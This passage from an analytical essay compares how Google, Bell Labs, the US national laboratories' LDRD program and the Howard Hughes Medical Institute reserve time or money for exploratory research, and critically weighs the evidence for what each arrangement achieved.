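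But the same people confirmed that most of their colleagues did not use the time. One said that 2 of the 14 people on his team had 20 percent projects, and doubted that most engineers had ever had one. He wrote that a side project took concentration as well as hours away from the main project, which was usually late already. Another engineer's manager allowed only projects that contributed directly to the team's core work. Colleagues advised a third engineer not to start a new project so early in his time at Google, or at least to make sure it would help his performance reviews, but he ignored the advice and was glad he had.

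These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Google had probably kept the rule, but each department applied it differently, and deadlines or concerns about promotion could discourage people as effectively as a refusal. The approval requirement may not have been new. In a comment on Berkun's essay, Carl Gutekunst wrote that a 20 percent project was a formal project that employees had to register and get management to approve. His comment is unverified and contradicts what the engineers told Quartz's readers, but a company with thousands of engineers and no written guidelines could easily have had both practices.

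Mayer gave her bluntest description of 20 percent time after she had left to run Yahoo. Business Insider's *The 'Dirty Little Secret' About Google's 20% Time, According To Marissa Mayer* traces it to a meeting with Yahoo's staff, who kept asking when they would get 20 percent time too. She told them that Google's version was "really 120% time", because people did it on top of a full job. She had a reason to play down a benefit she was not offering. Still, her description matches her earlier remarks about evenings and weekends, and the engineer who had turned his project into a product called it fair.

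Not every Google employee did 20 percent projects on top of a full workload. Search Engine Roundtable's *Googler Says He Does 20% Time, Not 120% Time* (2015) reported the objection of Colin McMillen, who had been running a 20 percent project at Google since 2010. He said he usually arrived at about 9:00 or 9:30 and left between 5:30 and 6:30.

The only company-wide figure comes from Laszlo Bock, then Google's head of human resources. Business Insider's *The truth about Google's famous '20% time' policy* reports from his book *Work Rules!* that about 10 percent of employees were using the time when the company last checked. He wrote that people typically began by spending 5 or 10 percent of their time on an idea and spent more once it showed results. If a tenth of the staff each took a full day a week, side projects would have used 2 percent of Google's working time. If they each spent 5 to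 10 percent of their time, the total would have been 0.5 to 1 percent.

Bock did not think this mattered much, because "the idea of 20 percent time is more important than the reality of it". He may be right about the permission to explore, which takes little to grant and which Mayer and Buchheit also valued more than the hours. But if so, Google's experience provides hardly any evidence about what happens when an organization actually reserves a fifth of everyone's time.

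### Area 120 and after

In 2016 Google set up Area 120, an internal incubator whose name alludes to 20 percent time. Employees pitched ideas, and those whom Google selected left their regular jobs to work on their ideas full time. This removed the conflict with a main project that had kept many engineers from using their free day. But a small group now had to approve an idea before anyone could spend serious time on it, a step that 20 percent time had let engineers avoid. Such a group might have rejected AdSense, which most of Buchheit's colleagues considered a bad idea until they saw it running.

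Some Area 120 projects did well enough to leave the incubator. Tables, a tool for tracking work, moved to Google's cloud business, and Byteboard, which ran technical job interviews, became a separate company. But a separate unit is also easy to cut when a company wants to save money. Managers can restrict individual engineers' side projects in many small ways, but they cannot end them all at once. In September 2022 Google canceled half of Area 120's 14 projects, and in January 2023, when it announced about 12,000 job cuts, it laid off most of the incubator's remaining staff.

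There appears to be no public count of how many Google employees used 20 percent time in 2025 or 2026. Bock's estimate is more than a decade old and predates the layoffs, which may have made employees more reluctant to spend a day a week away from the work their managers judge them on.

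## Bell Labs and freedom within a mission

Bell Telephone Laboratories, owned by the telephone monopoly AT&T and its manufacturing company Western Electric, let a small part of its staff explore nearly all the time, whereas 3M and Google gave most of their technical staff a small part of the week. *The Link Between Science and Invention* (Nelson, 1962) puts the laboratories' workforce at about 11,000, a third of them scientists and engineers. About 15 percent of these professionals, or some 500 people, worked in the research department. 3M's fifteen percent rule nominally set aside the same share of technical labor, but Bell's researchers did not have to fit their exploration around another job.

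Bell Labs produced the transistor, information theory, the communications satellite and the Unix operating system. Popular accounts attribute this to the freedom its researchers had, but Mervin Kelly, who became director of research in 1936 and was president from 1951 to 1959, also suggested the basic lines of their research. Missouri S&T's *Inventing the future at ‘the idea factory’*, which draws on Jon Gertner's history of the laboratory, says that Kelly hired the best researchers he could find and then got out of their way. 1517's *Why Bell Labs Worked* likens his attitude to that of Alexander Graham Bell, who paid for his associates' work and let them take the credit. The passage it quotes says that Bell, too, "suggested the basic lines of research".

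### A small department in a large laboratory

Most people at Bell Labs had a boss and an assigned project. Aceso Under Glass' *The Boring Part of Bell Labs* (2025) describes the applied division at Holmdel, New Jersey, where the author's father designed slide rules that helped salesmen estimate costs.

Kelly divided the technical work into three parts, and *Mervin Joe Kelly* (Pierce, 1975) quotes his explanations. The first part was research and "fundamental development", which meant building the first working versions of really new devices. Kelly left this work unscheduled because nobody could predict how it would go. The second part was systems engineering. The systems engineers, about 10 percent of the scientific and technical staff, decided which new equipment was worth developing and what it had to do. Kelly recruited them from research, development and telephone operations so that they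 understood both the new science and the existing network. The third part, the design of specific telephone equipment, followed a detailed program.

These engineers also brought the network's problems to the researchers. Gilliam (2023), in *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?*, gives the example of an engineer who notices that the company spends heavily on maintaining wires in certain climates and tells the metallurgists. He also repeats an executive's claim that a new plastic covering for telephone cables saved more than the laboratory's entire research budget for the decade. He does not show that a systems engineer found the problem the covering solved, but a researcher could easily have missed it because the cost was part of a maintenance budget.

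According to Gilliam, the researchers' one firm duty was to help any colleague who asked. In return, Kelly kept other demands away from them. Professional managers handled the budgets, workshops and typists. Once researchers had built a simple working model of a device, a separate group took over its development, because Kelly believed that scientists who stayed with a product lost touch with their field. Both groups worked in the same building, so the researchers still heard what the developers needed.

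Outside the research department, exploration looked more like Google's 20 percent time. In 1966 two systems engineers, Dick Frenkiel and Phil Porter, began planning a mobile telephone network. A third, Joel Engel, joined them in his spare time because he was bored with his assigned project, a kind of beeper. Kelly used to tell new employees that Bell paid them for seven and a half hours a day but based their raises and promotions on what they did in the other sixteen and a half.

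### Electron waves and radio noise

Bell Labs had no policy of free research in its early years. Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great* describes what happened to two physicists when their assigned work led them to questions of their own.

Clinton Davisson's assignment grew out of a patent dispute over vacuum tubes, the glass devices that amplified signals before the transistor. He became curious about whether electrons behave like waves and had to persuade his managers to let him find out. In 1927 he showed that they do, with an experiment on electron diffraction, the spreading and overlapping typical of waves. Ten years later he became the first scientist at an American industrial laboratory to win a Nobel Prize in physics.

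Karl Jansky was looking for the sources of static in transatlantic radiotelephone calls. In 1932 he discovered that some of it came from interstellar space, and so founded radio astronomy. According to Invention & Technology, management barred him from researching the subject further. Nelson, who interviewed scientists and administrators at Bell, says more mildly that managers asked Jansky to change his line of research.

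The decisions make some sense from AT&T's point of view. Its network depended on vacuum tubes, so a better understanding of electrons might well pay off, whereas a telephone company could do nothing about noise from the stars once it knew the source. Invention & Technology similarly explains the decision about Jansky by saying that radio astronomy lay outside the laboratory's domain. Still, astronomy probably lost more from that decision than AT&T saved. In the 1960s two other Bell researchers, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, discovered radiation left over from the Big Bang. Physics World's *What made Bell Labs special?* (2012) points out that their discovery also came from an effort to get cleaner telephone signals.

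### The transistor

Kelly wanted to replace the electromechanical switches in telephone exchanges, which were expensive to maintain. He thought switches made from semiconductors might work instead. Semiconductors are materials, such as silicon and germanium, that conduct electricity less well than metals, and a switch made from them would have no moving parts. But Bell's engineers were still making semiconductor devices by rules of thumb. They made some devices with copper from one particular mine because it worked best, though nobody knew why it did.

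Kelly therefore hired young physicists who knew quantum mechanics. In 1938 he put a few of them, including William Shockley, into a small group that could choose its own problems within the semiconductor field. He warned his superiors in 1940 that such work would bring the business no immediate results but might prove very important.

The Second World War interrupted this arrangement. Shockley left for war work, and Bell's remaining semiconductor research concentrated on military devices. Radar sets needed rectifiers, which let current through in only one direction, and vacuum tubes could not handle radar's short wavelengths. Russell Ohl, a Bell chemist, had tested more than a hundred materials and settled on silicon, and the laboratory's metallurgists learned to purify it. A group at Purdue University did the same for germanium. Researchers also learned to add tiny, measured amounts of other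 elements to control how the crystals conducted. The war took physicists away from basic questions, but when they came back they had far better materials. John Pierce, another Bell researcher and later Kelly's biographer, said that without these materials nobody would have "stood a ghost of a chance of making a transistor".

Kelly knew that other laboratories had learned the same lessons from radar. To meet the competition, he reorganized the physicists in July 1945 and made solids their main subject instead of vacuum tubes. Shockley and S. O. Morgan led a new solid-state group with a budget of about $500,000 a year, enough for 20 to 30 scientists. Probably fewer than half of them worked on semiconductors. They included theorists, experimental physicists, a physical chemist and a circuit expert, and they could get help from the metallurgists.

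Shockley wanted to build a semiconductor amplifier, but the group's early reports did not mention one. They described the group's purpose as advancing knowledge of semiconductors and listed possible devices only as examples. His first idea was to apply an external electric field to a piece of semiconductor, which should have changed the number of electrons free to carry current. In experiments in 1946 and 1947, the effect was about a thousandth of what he had calculated and sometimes in the opposite direction.

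Riordan (2010), in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, says Shockley asked John Bardeen, who had just joined, to find out why. Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were shielding the interior from the field. He and Walter Brattain then spent more than a year studying the surface. In one of these experiments, late in 1947, they placed two contacts close together on a germanium crystal and found that connecting a battery to the first increased the current through the second. They had made an amplifier, though it worked on a different principle from the one Shockley had in mind.

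The extra current came from "holes", which are gaps left by missing electrons and move through a crystal like positive charges. These holes were flowing from one contact to the other. The type of germanium in the experiment contains many free electrons and few holes, so physicists had concentrated on the electrons. Once Shockley understood that holes mattered, he worked out a sturdier design, the junction transistor, on paper. His colleagues had a reliable version by 1951.

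Nelson argued that no planner could have chosen this route in 1945, because nobody could see which design would work until the surface experiments were over. He found no schedule and no formal division of tasks. Scientists dropped what they were doing to help with a colleague's problem if it interested them, and for about two years nobody pressed them for practical results. Still, management had chosen the field and the people, and Shockley kept drawing the group's attention to amplifiers. Nelson could not tell how much of Shockley's influence came from authority and how much from enthusiasm.

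Without Bell Labs, someone else would probably have made a semiconductor amplifier before long. Many people in the field thought one was possible, and Nelson believed that the work at Purdue might have led to it. In Germany, Robert Pohl had made an amplifying crystal in 1938, although it had no practical use. Bell's arrangement most likely brought the transistor forward by some years. The transistor is also a single case, which Nelson chose as a model of invention based on new science when its success was already well known. Pierce writes that all of Kelly's ambitious engineering programs eventually succeeded, but he does not list the research that failed, so the laboratory's results per researcher remain unknown.

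### Information theory and Shannon's later freedom

Claude Shannon had more freedom than the transistor group. His information theory, published in 1948, gives a way to measure information and calculate how much of it a noisy line can carry. He seems to have developed it largely on his own initiative, and it was the kind of thing a telephone company needed to know.

Gilliam says that most of the well-known stories about Shannon juggling, building chess machines and riding a unicycle down the corridors date from after 1948, when management rewarded him by letting him do as he liked. Before that, his life at the laboratory was fairly standard. He worked on cryptography and on aiming guns during the war, studied how to carry calls more efficiently, and often advised engineers. When he decided to leave for MIT in 1956, he wrote to his supervisor that his freedom had always seemed to him "something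 of a special favor".

Gilliam thinks Shannon achieved almost nothing with the extra freedom. Physics World's reviewer, who spent three summers at Bell Labs in the 1980s, says Shannon's productivity dropped sharply after he left. Neither account proves that freedom harmed him. Hardly anyone makes a second discovery as big as information theory, so his later years would probably have seemed unproductive under any rules. But the unicycle came after information theory, so people are wrong to cite it as an explanation.

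### Pierce's objection

*For every person who needs more freedom* (2026), a post on the blog Isegoria, includes part of a 1979 interview in which Pierce describes his arrival at Bell Labs in the 1930s. His managers told him to do research on vacuum tubes and left the rest to him. He didn't know what to do, and some of the people working near him were secretive. He called this "close to cruel and unusual punishment".

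Shockley, who had arrived at about the same time, taught Pierce a good deal. By talking to others, Pierce found out that the company's amplifiers needed better tubes, and he worked on those until the war made radar more urgent. He described the process as "osmosis rather than direction". He concluded that "too much freedom is horrible", especially for people without experience, and guessed that for each person who needs more freedom, ten need more help finding their way.

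Pierce, a talented newcomer, learned what the company needed and chose his problems accordingly, but he got there partly by luck, and a less able or more timid recruit might have wasted years. Gilliam is therefore too generous in treating this story as the system working exactly as it should. On the other hand, the ten-to-one ratio is a guess by a man who had spent much of his career as a manager. Pierce loved his freedom once he was established. According to Gertner, whom Gilliam quotes, he spent his days at Bell doing whatever suited him and adjusted badly to Caltech, where he had to give lectures at fixed times. He also complained that nobody at a university really cares what a professor is doing, whereas people at Bell were waiting for the results.

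Bell's managers apparently took a similar view of experience, since Nelson reports that they gave young scientists less freedom than senior ones. They tried not to forbid anyone from working on a topic. If a researcher moved into a new field and colleagues found it promising, the laboratory hired more people to work on it. If colleagues did not, managers eventually asked the researcher to "return to the fold, or leave".

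Bell Labs managers seldom had to direct researchers toward particular subjects, because they had already determined most of the research direction through hiring. The laboratory employed no geneticists and few organic chemists, so nobody was likely to start a project in those fields. Business Week wrote in 1954 that the freedom was partly "illusory", since Bell chose people who would do what it wanted without any pressure. That description is fair but hardly a criticism, because someone who loves semiconductors and is paid to study them as he pleases still has a freedom that an engineer with a schedule lacks.

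### Why the laboratory did well

The effect of freedom on Bell Labs' success is hard to separate from the effects of other conditions, because its best years had all of them at once. Its history before and after those years helps a little in telling them apart.

AT&T's monopoly helped Bell Labs do long-term research, but it does not fully explain the lab's success. Riordan says that a few pennies of every dollar customers paid for long-distance calls went to research and development at Bell Labs and Western Electric. With that income, managers could support work that might not produce useful results for decades. AT&T could also count on still running the telephone network then, so it could use almost any improvement. But the company already had this money in 1930, when, according to Invention & Technology, its laboratory did not stand out from those of RCA, Du Pont and General Electric. The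 funding was not automatic, either. Kelly twice handed in his resignation because he thought AT&T was underfunding important work, and got the funds both times.

The end of the monopoly is better evidence that the money mattered. A legal settlement broke up the Bell System in 1984, for reasons unrelated to the quality of its research. AT&T kept the laboratory but now had to compete. By 1990 Penzias, who had become head of research, had reorganized it around the company's near-term needs. Robert Dynes, a physicist who left, said that good research had once been enough, but that it was now judged by its relevance to the business. The laboratory's freedom did not last long without a stable income, although that income did not guarantee great research.

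Bell also had its pick of scientists, which may have mattered more than anything. Few companies wanted physicists during the Depression. A historian quoted by Invention & Technology counted four research openings for them nationwide in 1937. After the war physicists had more choices, and new firms in California offered them shares as well as salaries. In 1958 engineers at two younger companies, Fairchild Semiconductor and Texas Instruments, invented the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one chip. Bell Labs still had its monopoly income and academic freedom, but it had lost talent, and a 1956 settlement with the government had barred it from the computer business.

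Freedom helped Bell recruit scientists. Nelson says that Bell's salaries were not especially high for an industrial laboratory, but that many scientists were willing to work there who would not have worked at any other industrial laboratory. Davisson's research on electron waves helped attract Shockley. If so, AT&T gained something from letting Davisson follow his curiosity, even if it never sold a product based on electron waves.

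The last explanation is that researchers worked close to real problems. Davisson, Jansky and Penzias all made discoveries that began with telephone equipment, and Bardeen's work on surfaces began with a failed amplifier. Pierce called a research institute with no ties to teaching, manufacturing or operations a "terribly sterile idea". The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, later gave its staff similar freedom but had no telephone network to supply problems. Purdue's physicists had good materials and the freedom of a university, but Nelson suspected that a laboratory also needs scientists who badly want to build a device. His case study cannot show how much that desire contributed, because the Bell group had Shockley's ambition along with all its other advantages.

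### What a small organization can copy

Kelly thought that Bell's approach would work on a much smaller scale. He wrote that any company with 50 or more professionals could build a productive and profitable research effort by assigning 10 percent of them to basic research, which is five people in a company of 50. Pierce, writing in 1975, suspected that Kelly had overestimated how much research industry would do, because Kelly had spent his career in a business with unusually steady support.

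Nelson also doubted that a small company could pay several first-rate scientists for two years with no promise of a product. If it made only a few things, it probably could not use whatever they discovered. This second problem is less serious for a nonprofit that is happy for others to use its findings, but the first applies to anyone with a short grant.

A small organization cannot copy AT&T's monopoly or the job market of 1937. It also cannot have in-house metallurgists, but it can partly compensate by working with outsiders, as Shockley's group did with university physicists through letters and visits. Separating research from development, as Kelly did, is also difficult because it requires a second team to take over the work, and it may not be desirable. Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore had seen how hard it was to get research into production at Fairchild, so they chose not to have a separate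 research laboratory when they founded Intel.

The systems engineer's role is easier to copy. Gilliam recommends at least one systems engineer for every ten or so basic researchers and considers someone doing the job a day or two a week only a half-measure. He bases this on his reading of the big industrial laboratories and offers no test of it in small ones. A group of five could hardly spare a full-time person, but one member could regularly visit the intended users of its results and bring back a list of their problems.

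Bell's other practices require fewer resources. A small laboratory can choose its field when it hires and then let people pick their own problems. It can let them change direction without asking permission, and expect them to help each other as long as requests for help don't take up all their time. It can also do better than Bell did with the young Pierce by giving each newcomer a first problem and an experienced colleague to talk to.

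## Reserving money instead of hours: the US national laboratories and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute

The US Department of Energy pays for exploration at its 17 national laboratories by adding a few percent to the price of their other work, which ranges from nuclear weapons to solar cells and particle physics. AT&T funded Bell Labs in a similar way, out of its telephone customers' bills. The department's research reserve is called Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD). Scientists can apply for money to pursue their own ideas, rather than getting a free day each week, and the money covers their hours as well as their equipment.

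The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity that supports biomedical research, also sets money aside for exploration, but it chooses scientists instead of proposals. Three economists have compared the scientists it funds with similar scientists on ordinary grants. There appears to be no comparable study of staff at 3M or Google.

### A charge on other work

The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the laboratories before the Department of Energy existed, wanted the laboratories to choose some of their own work so that they could keep good scientists and react quickly to new discoveries. In 1977 Congress let laboratory directors spend "a reasonable amount" of their operating budgets on projects that employees suggested. The Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026) dates the formal program to 1985 and its present name to 1991.

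Congress has argued about the amount ever since. It set a limit of 6 percent for fiscal year 1991, cut it to 4 percent for 2000, restored it to 6 percent a year later, raised it to 8 percent from 2006 and returned it to 6 percent in 2014. The 2006 increase was smaller than it looks because Congress also told the department to start charging LDRD projects their share of the laboratories' overhead.

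Congress has also set a minimum for the three laboratories that mainly work on nuclear weapons, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. The U.S. Code's *Laboratory-directed research and development programs* (2025) requires the Secretary of Energy to give each of them between 5 and 7 percent of its national security funds for LDRD. For contractor-operated laboratories in general, the U.S. Code's *Funding for laboratory directed research and development* sets only the 6 percent maximum. The law therefore guarantees LDRD some funding at the three weapons laboratories, as well as limiting how much it can take from other programs. Neither 3M nor Google ever promised its staff a minimum that outsiders could check.

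Each laboratory collects the money through its overhead rate, as a percentage of the cost of all its other work except major construction. In fiscal 2025, an agency that ordered $1 million of work from Sandia also paid about $55,000 for LDRD. At Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory, the charge would have been about $7,400. The table gives the department's figures for six laboratories and the total for all 17.

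| Laboratory | LDRD spending, fiscal 2025 | Rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | $265 million | 5.5% | 536 |
| Los Alamos | $227 million | 5.5% | 443 |
| Lawrence Livermore | $177 million | 5.9% | 247 |
| Oak Ridge | $65 million | 3.1% | 217 |
| Lawrence Berkeley | $29 million | 2.4% | 121 |
| Fermilab | $3 million | 0.7% | 28 |
| All 17 laboratories | $1,007 million | 4.25% | 2,648 |

The three weapons laboratories account for two-thirds of the spending. An average project cost about $380,000 that year. The Department of Energy's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development Annual Reports* list $527 million in spending and 1,662 projects for fiscal 2014. Spending has nearly doubled since then, before adjusting for inflation. Growth had slowed by 2025, when spending rose by 2 percent and the number of projects fell by one.

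A rate of 4.25 percent is less than a third of what 3M's rule nominally allows, but the laboratories' accounts show that they actually spent the money on the program. Laszlo Bock's estimate for Google implied that exploration took up at most 2 percent of working time, so the laboratories may explore more than Google did, despite Google's more generous rule.

### How scientists get the money

GAO's *Federal Research* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how the laboratories choose projects. Scientists propose them independently. Panels of reviewers and laboratory managers rank the proposals by scientific merit and by how much they might matter to the laboratory's future, and the director uses these rankings to choose projects. The Department of Energy must agree to each project before work starts. At the time of GAO's review, a project generally cost between $100,000 and $300,000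 and lasted two or three years. The Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2024 Report to Congress* (2024) mentions a limit of 36 months, which the department had extended for five projects because of delays during the pandemic.

According to ASCAC, a committee that advises the department on scientific computing, LDRD is the only discretionary research money a laboratory director has for strengthening the laboratory's main areas of expertise and preparing it for the future.

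Scientists have less freedom under this arrangement than Google's engineers had, because they must describe an idea well enough to persuade a panel. Someone who has only a hunch, or only a few hours to spare for an experiment like Paul Buchheit's, may not find it worth applying. But successful applicants get time and a budget that a manager is less likely to take back.

Most staff get none of this money. According to GAO figures reported in the trade publication Exchange Monitor, LDRD supported 4,556 of the 28,143 positions at the three weapons laboratories in fiscal 2015, or about 16 percent, for at least some of the time. It supported only 1,015 for half their time or more. An average of 4 or 5 percent can therefore mean that a few people explore nearly full time, many do so occasionally and a large majority never do.

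Many of the people who charge time to LDRD are postdoctoral researchers, who have recently finished a doctorate and work on temporary contracts. At Los Alamos, 262 of the 427 postdocs charged substantial amounts of time to it. Managers at the weapons laboratories told GAO that weapons work does not readily attract qualified newcomers, and that LDRD lets them try out young scientists before offering them permanent jobs. LDRD also gives some new employees work while they wait for a security clearance. Managers at the laboratories that do mostly basic research called the program important but less essential for recruiting, because their ordinary work was already attractive.

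That difference makes the managers' claim more believable, because if they had only wanted to defend their budgets, all of them would have had reason to call LDRD vital. But we still can't tell from this how many of the postdocs would have come anyway. Managers at the Idaho laboratory attributed about 40 percent of the scientists and engineers they had hired in four years to LDRD investments, but they had no similar laboratory without the program for comparison.

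A law for the 1997 fiscal year requires the Secretary of Energy to report annually on LDRD spending so that Congress can judge how far the work supports national security. The department also accounts for each laboratory's spending, and the secretary must affirm that work paid for with other agencies' money benefits those agencies. Each laboratory writes its own annual report, which Los Alamos National Laboratory says includes a short summary of every project and standard performance measures. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) lists peer-reviewed publications, student numbers and professional fellowships among the things it tracks.

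These records are far better than anything 3M or Google has published, because someone could take a random sample of a year's projects from the lists and find out what became of each one, including the failures. A count of publications leaves out projects that failed without producing a paper.

### Six percent of the money, a quarter of the papers

The most striking figures in favor of LDRD come from *The Effectiveness of Laboratory-Directed Research and Development*, by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. The study compared LDRD with all other work at Sandia, Livermore and Los Alamos from fiscal years 2011 to 2015. LDRD received about 6 percent of the funding but produced 22 to 30 percent of the publications and 27 to 50 percent of the patents.

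Taken at face value, if 6 percent of the money produces 22 percent of the papers and the other 94 percent produces 78 percent, a dollar of LDRD yields more than four times as many papers as a dollar spent on anything else. At the upper end of the range, it yields nearly seven times as many. For patents, the ratio is between about six and sixteen. A director who accepted these ratios would have reason to move as much money as possible into LDRD.

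Most of the other 94 percent was never meant to produce papers. GAO describes the mission of these laboratories as applied research to develop nuclear weapons technologies. Scientists cannot publish classified results, and the budget also covers other operating costs. Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million and publishes 100 papers, 25 of them from $6 million of LDRD. LDRD then produces about 4.2 papers per million dollars, and the rest of the budget produces about 0.8. But if only $20 million of the remaining $94 million pays for research that can be published, that research produces 3.75 papers per million dollars, nearly as many as LDRD.

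Selection probably accounts for some of what is left. The center calls the application process highly competitive, and projects that a panel picks as the best of many proposals should do better than the average project, whoever had the idea. Such selection also means that a bigger program would do less well per dollar, since the extra money would go to proposals that the panel now rejects. The scientists are atypical too. Postdocs need publications to get their next job, and many of them would have published a lot on any unclassified project.

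It is also hard to tell how much credit LDRD should get for a result. In fiscal 2015, about 3,500 people at these three laboratories spent less than half of their time on LDRD. A physicist might have an idea during a weapons program, test it with LDRD money and write the paper using equipment that the weapons program had bought. If the laboratory counts that as an LDRD paper, it credits LDRD with all of the output, even though LDRD was only one of several sources of money. 3M's optical film raised the same difficulty.

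Since fiscal 2018, Congress has prohibited the weapons laboratories from using LDRD money for general and administrative overhead. A dollar of LDRD therefore buys more research than it did when the center collected its figures, while other programs still pay for administration. This difference will further distort the comparison if anyone repeats it with newer data.

The center also calculated LDRD spending per publication at 13 of the largest programs and found that all but two spent less per publication than the national average. If that average includes corporate research and development, it will be high, because companies spend huge sums on developing products and have little reason to publish.

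The center's success stories are harder to dismiss but just as hard to interpret. A $484,000 LDRD project at Lawrence Berkeley laid the foundation for a $500 million British Petroleum grant that created a biofuels research institute. The center also credits the program with at least two Nobel Prizes. One such success could pay for many failures, and March's model of competition is a reason to care more about the rare winner than about the average project. But the center picked these examples because they succeeded, and it was arguing for a bigger LDRD program. It even cited Google's 20 percent time to show that the approach works.

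A fairer test would use the panels' rankings. A laboratory could follow, for ten years, the scientists whose proposals only just won funding and those whose proposals only just missed it. The two sets of proposals should be of similar quality. If the rejected scientists found other money and did equally well, LDRD would deserve little of the credit. The laboratories already have the proposals and the rankings, so the study would cost very little compared with a billion dollars a year.

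The law defines LDRD as creative and innovative work that a director selects to maintain "the vitality of the laboratory in defense-related scientific disciplines". Part of the idea is to have people who know a subject before the government needs them, and most of the value may lie in a few emergencies. Even a good study of papers and patents would leave out much of this official purpose, and no other measure that a laboratory could collect every year would capture the value in emergencies either.

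### The people who pay

House committees have complained about LDRD for decades, usually about how the laboratories raise the money. In its report on the 2001 budget, the Appropriations Committee objected that the charge came automatically off the top of every program, which put LDRD "in a completely protected funding category" at the expense of everything else. It wanted the department to request the money as a separate item in each part of the budget, so that LDRD would have to compete with other programs.

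Three years later the committee called the charge a "tax". Congress decides separately how much to spend on defense and on civilian work, but laboratory directors could pool money from both and spend it as they liked. Other government agencies that hired the laboratories also had to pay the charge and sign a statement that LDRD benefited them and was consistent with the laws that funded them. The committee's investigators found that only slightly more than half of these customers could reliably make that statement. Most signed anyway because they saw no real alternative.

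GAO answered mainly on legal grounds in the 2004 report that the committee had requested. An agency that orders work from a national laboratory is much like one that buys from a private company. The price includes the supplier's costs of doing business, and research is one of them. None of the officials GAO spoke to at six agencies objected to the charge or knew of a case in which their agency had refused to pay it. The Department of Energy argued that all customers benefit from a laboratory with up-to-date science, and that basic research often proves useful for both defense and civilian purposes. Sensors that detect traces of radioactive or biological material are one example.

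The legal argument is sound, but it doesn't show whether the customers get good value. A buyer who dislikes paying for 3M's research can buy tape from another company, but an agency that needs a nuclear weapons laboratory has only three to choose from, and all of them charge for LDRD. The lack of complaints isn't very reassuring either, because some officials hardly knew about the program. Senior finance officials at the Department of Transportation and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told GAO that they had never received the letter explaining it.

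The department's evidence that everyone benefits is also weak. In fiscal 2003, defense customers paid $243 million for LDRD and other customers paid $113 million. The department concluded that projects worth about $268 million would benefit defense and projects worth about $283 million would benefit civilian missions. Those benefit figures add up to $551 million, more than the $356 million that customers paid in total, because many projects counted towards both. A project on new materials can plausibly help almost anyone, so this test is easy to pass.

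The committee was right that customers pay for research they did not ask for, and that the arrangement makes the cost hard to see. But its remedy, direct funding from Congress, would have removed much of the protection. Lincoln Laboratory, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology operates for the Air Force, received about $25 million a year this way for a similar program. Supporters of such a program have to defend it in every budget negotiation, where a project with a definite purpose will usually sound better than one whose results nobody can predict. LDRD's supporters avoid this because its charge rises and falls with the laboratory's other work. Making the cost visible therefore conflicts with protecting the research, and publishing more about the results would probably serve customers better than exposing the money to annual bargaining.

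### Choosing people instead of projects

LDRD still requires scientists to explain in advance what they want to do. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute mostly avoids this by appointing people. Its investigators stay at their universities, run their own laboratories, and can change direction without writing a new proposal. In the 1990s, appointments lasted five years and were renewable, and the first review was fairly lenient. If the institute did not renew an appointment, it reduced the funding gradually.

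Most American biomedical scientists depend on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. An NIH grant typically pays for a particular project. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, describe these grants as having short review cycles, predefined deliverables and renewal policies that do not forgive failure. They asked whether similar scientists would do different work under the Hughes terms.

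The Hughes institute picks people who are already outstanding, so simply comparing its investigators with all other scientists would be useless. The economists instead compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but worked on NIH grants. They used each scientist's earlier record to estimate the chance of a Hughes appointment, then gave more weight to the prizewinners whose records made an appointment most likely, a method called propensity-score weighting.

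They then compared how much each group changed, a method known as difference-in-differences. Suppose the Hughes investigators each published two outstanding papers in the years before their appointment and five in the same number of years afterwards, while scientists in the weighted comparison group went from two to three. The method would attribute two of the investigators' three additional papers to the appointment, since the third would probably have come with age and experience.

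The appointment had its largest effect on the most successful papers. Hughes investigators published 39 percent more papers overall than the comparison group, but 96 percent more that were among the most cited 1 percent. They also had more failures, publishing 35 percent more papers that were cited less, after adjusting for age, than their least cited paper from before the appointment. Changes in their papers' subject keywords suggested that they were moving into new areas. Azoulay explained to MIT News that "the researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished."

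The increase in failures matters to the argument because it would be unexpected if the institute had merely spotted scientists who were about to get better at everything. But it is weaker evidence of risk-taking than it first appears. Failures rose by 35 percent and total output by 39 percent, so failures made up about the same share of the investigators' papers as they would have otherwise, while the share of great successes rose. The investigators may have taken more risks, with the worst failures missing from the data because they never became papers. Or they may have done a similar mixture of work and done it better. The change in keywords favors the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

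No statistical method can fully correct for how the institute chose its investigators. The economists could match scientists only on what they could measure, but the institute's reviewers could have known about a promising unpublished experiment or recognized unusual talent in a scientist whose record looked the same as a rival's. If so, some of these investigators would have outperformed the scientists they were matched with even on NIH grants. A lottery among the finalists would solve the problem, but the institute prides itself on its judgment and would understandably not want one.

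The study also measures the combined effect of everything that came with the appointment. Besides more years and more tolerance of failure, investigators got generous funding, demanding feedback from leading scientists, and a prestigious affiliation that may have attracted better students and more citations. A funder who copies only the freedom and provides a small grant should expect a smaller effect, and possibly none.

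Within those limits, this is stronger evidence than the company histories, because the economists followed a whole group of people, including those who did badly, and compared them with others who had similar records. On average, scientists who had already proved themselves seem to have used additional freedom well, which makes Claude Shannon's unproductive years at Bell Labs look less typical.

The study is less relevant to Pierce's worry about beginners, because the scientists in it were already running successful laboratories before their appointments. They were also biologists and medical scientists, who can often tell within a few years whether an experiment has worked and whose colleagues cite them in large numbers. Citations measure how much attention other scientists paid to a paper, but a weapons laboratory may benefit more from a result that one engineer uses than from one that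 many biologists cite.

The results are relevant to LDRD. Three years is a short time to enter a new field, and a scientist who must apply again afterwards has reason to choose a project that will succeed in that time. In 2004, one of the three parts of LDRD at Los Alamos was already aimed at postdocs, which is a step towards funding people rather than projects. A laboratory could go further and offer a few established scientists five or six years of support with no fixed project, then compare them with the runners-up.

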